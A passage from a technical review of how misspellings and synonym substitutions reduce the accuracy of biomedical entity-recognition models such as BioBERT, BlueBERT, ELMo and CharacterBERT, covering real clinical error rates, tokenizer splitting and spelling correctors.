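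ELMo's advantage on misspelled text therefore holds up, but it is large only for keyboard errors. Some of the advantage could come from the separate labelling network that the ELMo models used. Reading words as characters probably helps too. *CharacterBERT* (2020), a BERT variant that reads words this way, scored about five points higher than a comparable BERT on a medical inference task with 40% of words misspelled.

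### Which misspellings are worse?

On average, keyboard noise hurts the BERT models more than swap noise does, but swap noise hurts all three ELMo models more. Across the six biomedical models, the average drop in performance is similar for the two kinds of misspelling, at 44.4% for keyboard noise and 46.3% for swap noise.

This comparison is slightly uncertain because the 2020 and 2021 papers label BlueBERT's two noise scores on BC5CDR chemicals in opposite ways. The 2021 version (.583 with keyboard noise, .708 with swap noise) fits the general pattern, since all three BERT models do worse with keyboard noise in each of the other three settings. However, BioBERT does better with keyboard noise (.745) than with swap noise (.635) on the same chemical text, which supports the 2020 version. BlueBERT's score of .656 on swapped text after training on such text also supports the 2020 version, because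 under the 2021 labels that training would have lowered its score.

The evidence doesn't show which paper is right, but the effect on the averages is small. Exchanging BlueBERT's two scores would change the average drop for the biomedical BERT encoders from 43.1% to 41.4% under keyboard noise and from 34.3% to 36.0% in the other condition, so keyboard noise would still be worse.

The labels matter more for a claim in the 2020 paper, where Araujo and colleagues concluded that BlueBERT trained only on PubMed was usually more robust than the version also trained on hospital records. On chemicals with keyboard noise, the PubMed-only model scored .708 and the other model .578. If the PubMed-only model's correct score is .583, as in the 2021 paper, its 13-point lead shrinks to half a point, and each model leads in three of the six altered tests. The claim that training on hospital records makes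 the model less robust shouldn't be relied on until someone reruns the comparison.

BlueBERT's BC5CDR scores are otherwise identical in the two papers, which is also odd. The 2021 scores are supposed to be means of ten runs, with standard deviations from .003 to .011, so ten new runs would be very unlikely to reproduce the 2020 scores exactly. The group probably carried the 2020 scores over. That would be harmless if they were already means of ten runs, but the 2020 paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

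### Losses with only a few errors

The stress tests misspell about a third of all tokens, so they don't show what a few errors would do. In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) made one to four changes to each input text. Their recognition task used clinical trial abstracts in which annotators had marked patients, treatments and outcomes. They applied seven kinds of character error, including keyboard replacements and swaps, and tested three models trained on hospital notes.

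| Model | Clean F1 | Loss with up to one change | Loss with up to four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT | 73.6 | 6.1 points | 12.0 points |
| ClinicalXLNet | 77.7 | 7.3 points | 12.2 points |
| ClinicalELMo | 69.4 | 5.1 points | 10.6 points |

For ClinicalBERT, the first change lowers performance as much as the next three combined. If other models behave similarly, losses on lightly misspelled text would be larger than scaling down the stress-test losses proportionally would suggest. The names in this task differ from disease and chemical names, so the figures are only a rough guide to performance on BC5CDR.

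The ELMo model again lost the least, but its advantage over ClinicalBERT was only 1 to 1.5 points. Moradi and colleagues also tested each kind of error separately. With one change per text, ClinicalBERT lost 6.2 points from keyboard replacements and 6.9 from swaps, so the two kinds of misspelling have similar effects when errors are few.

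## Do the altered sentences resemble real medical text?

The stress tests contain far more misspellings than real medical text. Keyboard noise alters over a third of the tokens, while published error rates for clinical writing run from 0.1% to 10%. The synonym test is also flawed because some substitutes don't mean the same as the names they replace.

Whether the altered text is realistic is a separate question from whether its labels are still correct. Six misspelled words in one sentence of a journal abstract would be unrealistic, but a reader can still tell that "pregnahcy" means pregnancy, so its label can still be correct. A sentence with a badly chosen synonym may read normally but have incorrect labels.

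### How often do people misspell medical words?

*Unsupervised Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Clinical Free-Text* (Fivez, Šuster and Daelemans, 2017) lists five published spelling error rates, ranging from 0.1% (Liu and colleagues, 2012) to 10% in patient records (Ruch and colleagues, 2003). Lai and colleagues (2015) found a rate of 0.4% in clinical records. The other two rates, 4% and 7%, come from *A UMLS-based spell checker for natural language processing in vaccine safety* (Tolentino and colleagues, 2007). That paper used reports of adverse events after vaccination, so its rates may not apply to hospital notes.

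The table shows what each rate would mean in the BC5CDR test set, where sentences average 27 tokens, if each rate were a share of words and errors fell at random.

| Text | Error rate | Errors per sentence | Two-word names with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical text (Liu and colleagues) | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| Clinical records (Lai and colleagues) | 0.4% | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Vaccine reports, lower rate | 4% | 1.1 | 7.8% |
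| Vaccine reports, higher rate | 7% | 1.9 | 13.5% |
| Patient records (Ruch and colleagues) | 10% | 2.7 | 19.0% |
| BC5CDR with swap noise | 33.2% | 9.0 | most |
| BC5CDR with keyboard noise | 36.1% | 9.7 | most |

Even at the highest measured error rate, about four out of five two-word names would have no errors, whereas most names in the stress tests have at least one.

The measured rates differ by a factor of 100, and it isn't clear why. The three highest come from the two oldest studies, perhaps because spell checkers have since become more common, but the studies also used different kinds of text.

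Drug names are harder to spell than most words, so their error rate could be higher than the average for a whole note. In *A comparison of two user-friendly methods*, Dasaro, Sabra and colleagues (2024) examined the drug names that clinic staff typed at 183,600 health-monitoring visits for people who had worked at the World Trade Center site after the 2001 attacks. Among visits where their program found an anxiety drug, it found a correctly spelled one in 94.4%. The figure was 98.4% for asthma drugs and 94.6% for ulcer drugs.

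The figure for ulcer drugs is too low because the program mistook the "acid" in "folic acid" for a misspelling of the drug Axid at more than 2,000 visits. Without these false matches, the share rises to about 97%. But a visit counted as correct if it had one correctly spelled name, even if staff had misspelled another drug in the same group, so the study doesn't give an error rate per name. It does suggest that staff spelled drug names correctly most of the time.

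Patients seem to make more mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 14% of health search queries contain typing errors. The error rate per word is lower. It would be about 5% if every query had three words. The estimate is also old, since the cited study dates from 2004.

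None of these figures is for published abstracts, which make up all three stress-test collections. Abstracts usually go through copy editing and spell checking before they reach PubMed, so their error rate is probably near the bottom of the range or below it. Araujo and colleagues (2020) concede that "misspelling is not usual in medical resources", though they add that it does occur.

### What real errors look like

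Real misspellings can be messier and harder to read than the single changes that the stress-test program makes. Fivez and colleagues collected 873 misspellings from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, including "phebilitis" for phlebitis and "sympots" for symptoms. The first has a misplaced l and an extra i, and the second has two letters swapped and another missing, so neither keyboard noise nor swap noise could produce them.

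Clinical notes are also full of abbreviations and shorthand. Fivez and colleagues deliberately left these out of their collection, and the vaccine researchers had to expand them before processing their reports. The stress tests don't add abbreviations or shorthand. A BC5CDR abstract with keyboard noise still has the grammar and full sentences of a journal article, so a model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model would read a hurriedly written ward note, even one with few misspellings.

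### Tests with milder noise

One way to make misspellings more realistic is to collect them from people's writing. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) did this with Wikipedia's edit history. They compared successive versions of articles and kept pairs of removed and added words that differed by a single character edit, which gave them 9,370 English misspellings. This method would have missed "phebilitis", which is three edits away from "phlebitis". It also collects some grammatical mistakes, such as the French "je veut" for "je veux".

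Nine language models, with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average when tested on three tasks in up to six languages. They lost around 5 points when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but less than 1 point when classifying what a user wants.

For the third task, named entity recognition, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used artificial keyboard errors instead. Their test sentences consisted largely of names of people, places and organisations, which rarely appear among the Wikipedia misspellings. The results therefore apply to light artificial noise, with 8% to 11% of tokens altered, and not to real misspellings. The table gives each model's F1 multiplied by 100, averaged over the languages it was tested on.

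| Model | Clean | With keyboard errors | Loss in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 90.2 | 86.3 | 3.9 | 4.3% |
| XLM-R | 88.2 | 84.8 | 3.4 | 3.9% |
| mT5 (13 billion parameters) | 45.2 | 43.3 | 1.9 | 4.3% |
| Falcon (7 billion) | 50.7 | 46.0 | 4.7 | 9.3% |
| BLOOM (7 billion) | 58.1 | 49.8 | 8.3 | 14.3% |

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues conclude that the mT5 models are the most robust, but on this task the largest one loses the same share of its score as mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT. It loses fewer points mostly because it recognises names poorly even in unaltered sentences, where it scores half as high as mBERT.

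In the stress tests, keyboard noise cut plain BERT's score by 49.6%, more than ten times mBERT's relative drop here, with less than four times as many altered tokens. The comparison is rough because the names are different and the stress tests concentrate their errors on medical words. In this comparison, losses grow faster than the number of altered tokens, whereas in the clinical-trial experiment by Moradi and colleagues, the first change did the most damage. There is no reliable way to scale the stress-test losses down to the amount of noise in ordinary text.

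A study of colonoscopy reports used far fewer errors. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) built a system that works out when patients who have had polyps removed need another examination. A language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, extracts details such as each polyp's type and size from the patients' reports, and a fixed set of rules then applies the British guidelines. The researchers tested the extraction on reports from 100 procedures at a London hospital trust.

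To test robustness, the researchers put one to five errors into each report, including swapped, missing and extra letters, words split in two, and changes in capitalization. The table gives the scores for some of the fields on the original reports, along with the researchers' description of what happened when the errors were added.

| Field | Clean F1 | With one to five errors per report |
|---|---|---|
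| Specimen type | .998 | stable |
| Diagnosis | .981 | stable |
| Polyp size, from the colonoscopy report | .932 | size was the most sensitive field |

Zecevic and colleagues report that F1 "decreased only modestly" and conclude that the system is robust to realistic typing errors. The result is encouraging for that system, but it isn't strong evidence that misspelled names are harmless. The researchers guaranteed only that the key terms "polyp", "adenoma" and "dysplasia" were corrupted at least once in each noisy test set. With 215 specimens to score, a model could miss every misspelled "adenoma" and its F1 might barely fall. A report may also mention the same finding in several places, so the model can often recover it from another sentence. A measurement is harder to recover because a changed digit gives another plausible size, which may be why performance fell most for size.

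Zecevic and colleagues left synonyms out of their test because they considered them rare in practice, noting that "adenoma" has no exact equivalent. This is reasonable for colonoscopy reports, which use a small, standard vocabulary, but not for medical text in general. In the study by Dasaro and colleagues, clinic staff commonly recorded both the brand and generic names of a drug. A synonym test therefore resembles real writing more than heavy keyboard noise does, as long as it substitutes names that writers use.

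### Are the labels still correct?

A misspelled word keeps its label only if readers can still tell what the word was. Usually they can, but sometimes they need the context, as in an example that Fivez and colleagues repeat. "Enemia" means anemia in "iron deficiency due to enemia" and enema in "fluid injected with enemia". Anemia is a disease and an enema is not, so the correct label depends on the neighbouring words, and in the stress tests many of those words have errors too. Changing one letter of a two-letter abbreviation can also turn it into a different abbreviation.

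Such cases are probably too rare to explain much of the drop, since most of the words in the published examples are easy to read. Araujo and colleagues report no human scores on the altered sentences, though, so there is no measure of how many names an expert would miss.

The published synonym substitutions vary in quality:

| Substitution | Does the meaning stay the same? | Tokens | Is the type still right? |
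|---|---|---|---|
| stomach neoplasm → stomach tumor | Nearly | 2 → 2 | Yes |
| alpha-tocopherol → vitamin E | No, vitamin E includes other compounds | 1 → 2 | Yes |
| morphine → morphine sulfate | Nearly, but it specifies a salt | 1 → 2 | Yes |
| warfarin → potassium warfarin | No, it specifies a salt the writer did not name | 1 → 2 | Yes |
| arrhythmia → heart conduction disorder | No, the two conditions only overlap | 1 → 3 | Yes |

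The last of these substitutions is the furthest from a synonym. An arrhythmia is an abnormal heartbeat, whereas a conduction disorder is a fault in the path of the heart's electrical signal. A patient can have either condition without the other, so making this substitution in a medical record would change the diagnosis.

The change of meaning matters less for entity recognition, because the label depends only on the type of thing named. "Heart conduction disorder" is still a disease, and a model that has learned what disease names look like should mark it. All five substitutions keep the type of the original name. But they can't support the stronger claim by Araujo and colleagues that the synonym sets test whether a model can "understand synonymy relations". A model could recognise every substitute without linking it to the original name, and it would be right to treat arrhythmia and its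 substitute as different.

The boundaries of the names are more doubtful. The program labels the whole substitute as one name, but human annotators follow written rules about which words belong to a name and might have marked different words. In "potassium warfarin", for instance, they might mark both words as one chemical or only "warfarin". The usual order is "warfarin potassium", and the real abstracts used to train a model probably contain few names in the reverse order. If the model marks only "warfarin", exact matching counts this as an error, even though the model found the drug.

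Substitution can also make a name inconsistent with the text around it. Abstracts often introduce an abbreviation next to the full name, as in "acute renal failure (ARF)". If the program replaces the full name but leaves the abbreviation, the two no longer match, and the model loses a clue that real abstracts provide.

These problems could make the performance losses from synonyms look larger than they are, but the published papers don't show by how much. To check the program's entity boundaries, two annotators could label a few hundred of the altered sentences by the corpus's rules, without seeing the program's labels. If they agreed with the program about as often as human annotators agree on the original text, the boundaries would be sound.

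### Synonyms missing from the vocabularies

Even perfect substitutes from UMLS would cover only some of the names writers use. Blair, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the Impact and Extent of Undocumented Biomedical Synonymy*, estimate that the medical vocabularies in UMLS lack more than 90% of the synonyms for diseases and drugs that they are meant to record.

They adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. Suppose two people independently compile lists of 100 disease names each, and only 10 names appear on both. The second person has found 10% of the first list, which suggests that each list contains about 10% of all the names:

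estimated total = (100 × 100) / 10 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 190 different names, so about 810 are missing.

Blair and colleagues applied this reasoning to many vocabularies at once and found that they shared very few terms. The simple calculation assumes that the compilers worked independently and that every name was equally easy to find. But some vocabularies specialise, and common diseases attract more attention than rare ones, so their model allows for groups of concepts and terms that compilers record at different rates. They also tried the model on general English, where it again estimated that over 90% of near-synonyms were undocumented, and a crowdsourcing experiment supported that result. The exact percentage depends on the model, and UMLS has changed since 2014, but they observed the small overlap between vocabularies directly.

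Missing synonyms cause errors in practice. Blair and colleagues studied MetaMap, a program that links names in text to UMLS concepts, and found that 34% of its errors on NCBI-Disease and 14% on a second disease collection occurred because the vocabulary lacked the synonym the writer had used. They also found that documented synonyms accounted for 23% to 38% of the correct links made by four such programs, so writers of real abstracts often use names other than the standard one. However, linking a name to a concept is a different task from marking it, and Blair and colleagues note that programs can find names without a vocabulary.

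These gaps affect the stress tests in two ways. Where UMLS lists no true synonym, a search for the "most similar or related" term may return one that is only related, which could be how "heart conduction disorder" came to replace arrhythmia. The tests also leave out informal and new names that no vocabulary has recorded yet. A model's synonym score could be too low, because some substitutes are names that few authors would write, or too high, because the names missing from UMLS may be harder to recognise. The scores alone don't show which effect is larger.

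### What a severe test can show

Heavy noise is useful for finding a weakness even when it shows little about how often the weakness matters. If a test used the 0.4% error rate that Lai and colleagues measured, and every name in the NCBI-Disease test set had two words, about 8 of the set's 960 mentions would contain an error. A model that missed all eight would lose less than one point of recall, too little to distinguish it from a model that recognized them easily.

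The effect on ordinary text depends on how many names contain an error and how much worse the model does on those names:

lost recall ≈ share of names misspelled × drop in recall on a misspelled name

The stress tests help estimate the second quantity. BlueBERT's recall on diseases fell by 56.6 points with keyboard noise. If a misspelled name has the same effect in ordinary text, and each name has two words, BlueBERT would lose about half a point of recall when 0.4% of words are misspelled, 4 points at 4% and 11 points at 10%. These rough estimates may be too high because the stress tests also add errors to the words around each name, or too low because they leave out correctly spelled names that the model misses when a neighbouring word has an error.

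By this estimate, misspellings are a concern for someone who works with vaccine reports or badly typed patient records, but mostly not for someone who mines published abstracts for drug side effects. Synonyms are a concern for both, since authors choose freely among a drug's or disease's names even in carefully edited text.

A small average loss can still hide a serious error. Araujo and colleagues argue that a wrong prediction could put a patient's health at risk, and Dasaro and colleagues cite misspelled drug names as a known cause of mistakes in patient care. If a hospital used entity recognition to collect patients' drug allergies, one missed name could matter a great deal to one patient without visibly changing F1. In the system that Dasaro and colleagues studied, staff could carry a patient's drug list forward from the previous visit, including any misspellings, so a program that failed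 on a misspelled name once could fail on it at every later visit.

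## Why do misspellings make these models miss entities?

BERT-type encoders process words as pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and one wrong letter can change several of those pieces. The resulting combination is rare or absent in the training data, and the encoder often misses the name. Tests of character-level models only partly support this explanation. Correcting the spelling before recognition can help, but a corrector may also change a rare drug name that was already right.

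### How the tokenizer splits a drug name

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, goes back to a method that Schuster and Nakajima published in 2012 for Japanese and Korean text, according to *Between words and characters* (2021). *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how BERT's version works. The tokenizer first splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, removes those letters, and repeats the step on what is left. If it can't split the whole word this way, it replaces the word with a single "unknown" token.

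The vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. It lists pieces that start a word separately from pieces that continue one, so "end" as a word and "end" inside a longer word have different vectors.

The tokenizer splits words without regard to meaning. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) reports that BERT splits "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", which breaks up the ending "-itis" that marks an inflammation. The *CharacterBERT* paper lists the pieces of "paracetamol" as "para", "ce", "tam" and "ol". The tokenizer takes "para" first because it is the longest beginning of the word in the vocabulary. It then takes "ce" from "cetamol", "tam" from "tamol", and finally "ol".

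The next table adds two misspellings, split by applying the rule to a toy vocabulary that contains only those four pieces and the single letters. BERT's full vocabulary could split the misspelled words differently. The last column shows the result if the toy vocabulary also contains the whole word "paracetamol".

| Spelling | Toy vocabulary | With "paracetamol" added |
|---|---|---|
| paracetamol | para, ce, tam, ol | paracetamol |
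| paravetamol (keyboard noise) | para, v, e, tam, ol | para, v, e, tam, ol |
| praacetamol (swap noise) | p, r, a, a, ce, tam, ol | p, r, a, a, ce, tam, ol |

The keyboard error replaces "ce" with two single letters. The swap comes earlier in the word and replaces "para" with four single letters. Single letters occur in so many words that they give almost no information about this word.

The last column suggests a drawback of specialist vocabularies. "Paravetamol" shares three pieces with the correct spelling in the first toy vocabulary but none in the second. The *CharacterBERT* researchers built a vocabulary from medical text that kept paracetamol whole. About 13% of the words in their medical sample were single entries in that vocabulary but were split into pieces in BERT's. A misspelling could therefore harm an encoder with a medical vocabulary, such as PubMedBERT, more than it harms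 BioBERT. The 2021 stress tests don't include this comparison.

Published tokenizer output shows the same effect as the toy example. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) reports that BERT splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into nat, ue and e, and argues that the vectors of these pieces can't be combined into anything close to the vector for "nature". In *CharBERT*, Ma, Cui and colleagues (2020) removed one random letter from each noun in a collection of news articles, and about 78% of the nouns then had completely different pieces.

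The position of the error matters too. An extra letter at the end of a word can leave the main piece intact, as in an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), where "robustnesss" becomes robust, ness and s. An error near the beginning is probably worse for entity recognition, because the model usually labels a word from the vector of its first piece, as in Ma and colleagues' set-up. In "praacetamol", that piece is the letter p. The encoder mixes information from the other pieces into this vector, but the misspelling makes them less informative.

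Word2vec stores vectors only for whole words, so it can't build one for "paravetamol" from smaller pieces. This is consistent with its large drops in performance under both kinds of misspelling. *Noisy Text Data* tested something similar with BERT by splitting the text only at spaces, and BERT did even worse on misspelled text than with WordPiece. The comparison favours WordPiece because BERT had learned its vectors for WordPiece entries, but it suggests that poor fragments of a word are better than none.

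### Unfamiliar pieces

Short pieces alone can't explain the missed entities, because correctly spelled drug names are also split into many of them. *An Information Extraction Study* (2023) found that drug names in a collection of reports on drug side effects averaged 1.4 words and 4.8 pieces. That is about 3.5 pieces per word, compared with about 1.6 for the sentences as a whole. BioBERT uses the same kind of vocabulary and still scores .937 on chemicals in clean text.

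A better splitting method doesn't seem to help on clean text either. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) pretrained a biomedical encoder with a tokenizer that follows medical word parts more closely. That encoder was no better at entity recognition than one with the ordinary tokenizer.

One of their examples suggests why. The ordinary tokenizer splits "postinfectional" badly, into "postin", "fection" and "al". The word's nearest neighbours by input vector included "postinjection" and "postinfusion", which share the misleading piece "postin". Its five nearest neighbours by the encoder's output vector were all words about infection, so the encoder had learned what the pieces mean together.

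The model could learn this because a correctly spelled word is always split into the same pieces, and the training text may repeat them thousands of times. An 11-letter word can have hundreds of one-letter misspellings, most of which will be rare or absent in edited abstracts. If this explanation is right, "para, v, e, tam, ol" causes errors mainly because the model hasn't seen that sequence before.

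Unfamiliar drug names also cause errors. Funnell, Petousis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, trained BioClinicalBERT, an encoder for hospital text, to classify the drugs named in death records. It misclassified only 11 of 7,054 test records, but its errors included missing the sedative flualprazolam. It also missed some unfamiliar drug names in a second set of 3,335 records from later years. These results support the account only indirectly, because a name can be unfamiliar without being misspelled.

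Unusual splitting may harm large models less. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split Chinese test questions into single characters before giving them to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. Its score fell from 77.8 to 74.2 on a knowledge test and from 78.8 to 76.8 on arithmetic problems. However, this test changed only how the characters were grouped, while a misspelling also removes information.

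### Do models that read characters do better?

If subword splitting causes the losses, a BERT model without subwords should lose less. CharacterBERT allows a direct test because it keeps BERT's Transformer layers but replaces the subword vocabulary with ELMo's character network, which builds one vector for each whole word.

The network represents each letter as a vector of 16 numbers. Filters then slide along the word and respond to sequences of one to seven letters. The network keeps each filter's strongest response and combines these into the word's vector. "Paracetamol" has nine sequences of three letters, and changing the c to a v alters three of them (rac, ace and cet) and leaves six intact. Longer sequences are more likely to include the error, but a filter adds up contributions from every letter in the sequence, so six correct letters out of seven can still produce a similar response,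 whereas a vocabulary lookup requires an exact match.

The researchers trained CharacterBERT and an ordinary BERT on the same general and medical text. They compared the two on MEDNLI, a medical test in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They misspelled each word with a fixed probability, by removing, adding or replacing one letter or swapping two neighbouring ones.

| MEDNLI test | CharacterBERT's lead over BERT |
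|---|---|
| No added misspellings | less than 1 point (medians 84.95 and 84.25) |
| 40% of words misspelled, test set only | about 5 points |
| Misspellings in the training data too | smaller losses for both models, CharacterBERT still ahead |

The result supports the subword explanation, since the two models had the same training text and differ mainly in how they represent words. However, it comes from an inference task. The researchers also tested entity recognition on hospital notes, but without adding misspellings, and the models' median F1 scores were almost equal (89.24 for CharacterBERT and 89.01 for BERT).

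Ma and colleagues tested entity recognition on news text with CharBERT, a different model from CharacterBERT. CharBERT keeps BERT's subwords and adds a second channel that reads characters. The two channels exchange information after every Transformer layer. During further pretraining, the researchers also misspelled some words and trained the character channel to restore the originals.

They then tested it on CoNLL-2003, news articles in which the names of people, places and organisations are marked. They put an error into almost every word of four or more letters, which altered 49% of all words.

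| Model | Clean F1 | Misspelled F1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.2 | 60.8 | 30.5 |
| BERT with further pretraining on misspelled text | 90.7 | 71.5 | 19.2 |
| CharBERT | 91.8 | 76.1 | 15.7 |

CharBERT halved the drop in score on misspelled text, but most of the improvement came from pretraining on misspellings. That pretraining alone raised ordinary BERT's score on the misspelled text by 10.7 points. CharBERT's character channel and word-restoring task together added another 4.7.

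Ma and colleagues also removed CharBERT's parts one at a time, but they tested these versions on misspelled text only in a sentence-pair task. Without training on the word-restoring task, CharBERT scored 68.3, compared with 63.4 for BERT and 80.1 for the full model. Reading characters alone therefore added about five points, much as it did in the CharacterBERT experiment. Misspellings had lowered BERT's score by 27 points, so most of the loss remained. CharBERT still reads the damaged subwords, which may limit the benefit.

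They also measured how far misspelling the words moved the models' output vectors. On a scale where 0 means no change, the average was .099 for CharBERT and .061 for BERT, so the vectors of CharBERT, the more robust model, moved further. This complicates the usual explanation that a character model works because it gives a misspelled word nearly the same vector as the correct one. They suggest that CharBERT learned to represent misspelled words in a distinct way, which the labelling layer can then use.

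The ELMo results in the 2021 stress tests also only partly fit this explanation. The biomedical ELMo model held up much better than BioBERT with keyboard noise, but not with swap noise. Araujo and colleagues suggest that character input helps ELMo especially with swapped letters, which doesn't explain this pattern. In a filter that reads three letters at a time, a swap usually changes four sequences, while replacing a letter, as keyboard noise does, changes three. That difference also seems too small to explain the pattern.

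Later work hasn't settled the question. No test of a newer character-level or byte-level biomedical encoder on misspelled entity names appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Lu, McConeghy and colleagues (September 2026) came closest in *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained the medical versions of CharacterBERT and BERT from the 2020 experiment to decide whether a drug name was misspelled.

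| Test set | CharacterBERT F1 | BERT F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out names from RxNorm, a US drug vocabulary | .833 | .859 |
| Names from nursing-home records, absent from the training data | .696 | .669 |

Neither model leads consistently. The task also requires a model to detect the wrong letter, which an entity recogniser does better to ignore, so the result is only weak evidence against CharacterBERT's advantage on misspelled text. That advantage is still likely for entity recognition in medical text, but it has not been measured.

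### Correcting the spelling first

Another remedy is to correct the text before it reaches the encoder, without changing the encoder itself. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2022) built such a corrector in *MLM-based typographical error correction of unstructured medical texts for named entity recognition*. For each suspect word, it finds similarly spelled words in a dictionary drawn from PubMed abstracts. It then scores each candidate by how common it is and how well it fits the sentence, measuring fit by hiding the suspect word and having BERT predict it. In one example, it changes "righ" to "right".

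The researchers tested the corrector on NCBI-Disease and on real lung cancer pathology reports from a hospital in Seoul. A program created the spelling errors in both datasets by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters at random.

| Test set | Words misspelled | Recognition F1 before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 16% | .77 | .79 |
| Pathology reports | 7% | .60 | .85 |

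Correcting misspellings raised scores by 25 points on the reports and 2 points on NCBI-Disease. The model scored .89 on NCBI-Disease without errors, so correction recovered only about a sixth of the loss there.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to name length. In a long name, the correctly spelled words help the model recognise the misspelled one, so correcting the spelling helps less. About half the names in the reports are single words, while about a fifth of those in NCBI-Disease have four or more words. They also point out that histologic diagnoses, which they describe as the longest names in the reports, gained the least of the entity types that improved.

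Their detailed results don't fit this explanation well. The counts of first-word and later-word labels give the average length of each type of name in the test set. The table also includes an estimate of how many names contained an error, which assumes that errors were spread evenly across the text.

| Type of name | Average words | Names with an error (estimate) | Recall on first words before correction | After correction |
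|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ (reports) | 1.2 | 9% | .31 | .82 |
| Location (reports) | 3.1 | 21% | .25 | .79 |
| Operation (reports) | 2.0 | 14% | .54 | .97 |
| Histologic diagnosis (reports) | 2.6 | 18% | .83 | .99 |
| Disease (NCBI-Disease) | 2.1 | 31% | .73 | .74 |

Location names are longer on average than the disease names in NCBI-Disease, yet the model missed far more of them before correction and improved far more on them after it. Only about 9% of organ names should have contained an error, but the model missed 69%, so it must have missed many that were spelled correctly, perhaps because the reports are terse and it depended on a few neighbouring words. An uneven spread of errors or a problem in the experiment could also be responsible. The paper gives no score for the reports without errors, which would help to show how much of the loss the misspellings caused. Until someone repeats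 the test, the 25-point gain is a poor guide to the effect of correction elsewhere.

The corrector's own mistakes may be another reason for the small gain on NCBI-Disease, where its precision was .65 and its recall .81. If these figures have their usual meaning, it made about 4,900 changes, of which about 3,200 restored one of the 3,944 misspelled words and about 1,700 were wrong. Only about 750 misspelled words remained unrestored, so at least 970 of the wrong changes must have altered words that were already correct. That is nearly 5% of the correctly spelled words, and the true figure could be as high as 8%. The same calculation for the pathology reports gives between 0.7% and 2.6%. Reports often repeat the same terms, whereas abstracts contain many rare words that a corrector can mistake for errors.

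In the CharBERT paper, Ma and colleagues put an existing spelling corrector in front of ordinary BERT. The corrector raised F1 from 60.8 to 67.8 on the misspelled news text but lowered it from 91.2 to 82.5 on clean text. In a collection that mixed the two, the corrector would do more good than harm only if more than half the sentences were heavily misspelled. Published medical abstracts have far fewer such sentences.

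### A corrector that leaves doubtful words alone

A more cautious design makes fewer of these mistakes. *The Signal in the Noise* (Hassan, Wong and Woh, 2026) presents a correction layer for biomedical papers with scanning and file-conversion errors. It considers only words within two single-letter edits of the original and scores them by how often they occur alone and next to the neighbouring words. It replaces a word only if the best candidate outscores the original by a set margin. Extra rules protect words of up to three letters, abbreviations in capitals and identifiers such as "IL-6", the name of a protein. It also records all its decisions so that a person can check them later.

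On 2,104 hand-checked cases, the layer repaired 94.6% of the artificial errors and made no harmful changes to the correct control words. Hassan and colleagues then ran it before a simple word-counting classifier that sorted COVID-19 papers into three topics.

| Text given to the classifier | Macro-F1 (average over the three topics) |
|---|---|
| Clean | .7732 |
| With artificial errors | .7654 |
| With artificial errors, then corrected | .7717 |
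| Clean, then corrected | .7721 |

The correction layer recovered about 80% of the loss, but the loss was less than one point. Correcting clean text lowered the score by about a tenth of a point, so the layer must still have altered some correct words that the classifier used.

Hassan and colleagues also tried BioBERT on 103 abstracts with real conversion errors, and correcting the errors barely changed its topic scores. They conclude that BioBERT is fairly robust to mild noise. They suggest that its tokenizer splits damaged words into pieces that still make sense in context, but they didn't examine the pieces, and examples such as "natuee" are evidence against this explanation.

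This result is compatible with BioBERT's large losses in the stress tests. Misspellings hurt topic classification less than entity recognition, because an abstract about treatment contains many words that indicate its topic, while a misspelled drug name may occur only once. The stress tests also altered over a third of the tokens. With only 103 abstracts, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

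### Changing a rare but correct drug name

Drug names are especially hard for spelling correctors because many correctly spelled ones are rare. Lee and colleagues' dictionary excludes any word that occurred fewer than 20 times in their PubMed abstracts. This cut-off removes many misspellings but also the names of new drugs, which a corrector that relies on the dictionary may replace with more common words. The clinic program made the opposite mistake when it took the ordinary word "acid" in "folic acid" for the drug Axid.

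Lu and colleagues describe a general weakness of dictionary-based checkers, which flag correctly spelled names that are missing from the dictionary. Their trained models outperformed the dictionary on most measures, but even the better model reached an F1 of only .696 on unfamiliar names from nursing homes. Letting a program rewrite names is risky if it can't reliably tell which ones are wrong.

A spelling corrector's worst errors may not lower F1. If the corrector changes a rare drug's name to an ordinary word, the recogniser misses it and F1 falls. But if it changes the name to that of another drug, the recogniser can still mark the right span as a chemical and get full credit, because F1 checks only the boundaries and the type. A database built from the corrected text would then contain the wrong drug.

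Hassan and colleagues recommend keeping the raw text and turning on spelling correction only for sources known to have errors. An entity recognition system could also use the corrected text only to locate each name, then copy the name from the original. If the corrector had changed a rare drug's name to another drug's, the database would still store the name as the author wrote it.

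## Why do models miss an entity under another name?

A model may miss a synonym such as "heart conduction disorder" because the name never occurred in its training sentences. Damaged word pieces can't explain the miss, since the synonym is spelled correctly. In Kim and Kang's test on unaltered abstracts, BioBERT found 93.3% of the BC5CDR disease mentions whose names it had seen in training, but only 74.9% of those with a new name for a known disease. This weakness probably accounts for less than a third of the recall that BlueBERT lost when Araujo and colleagues substituted disease names.

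### Seen names, new synonyms and new concepts

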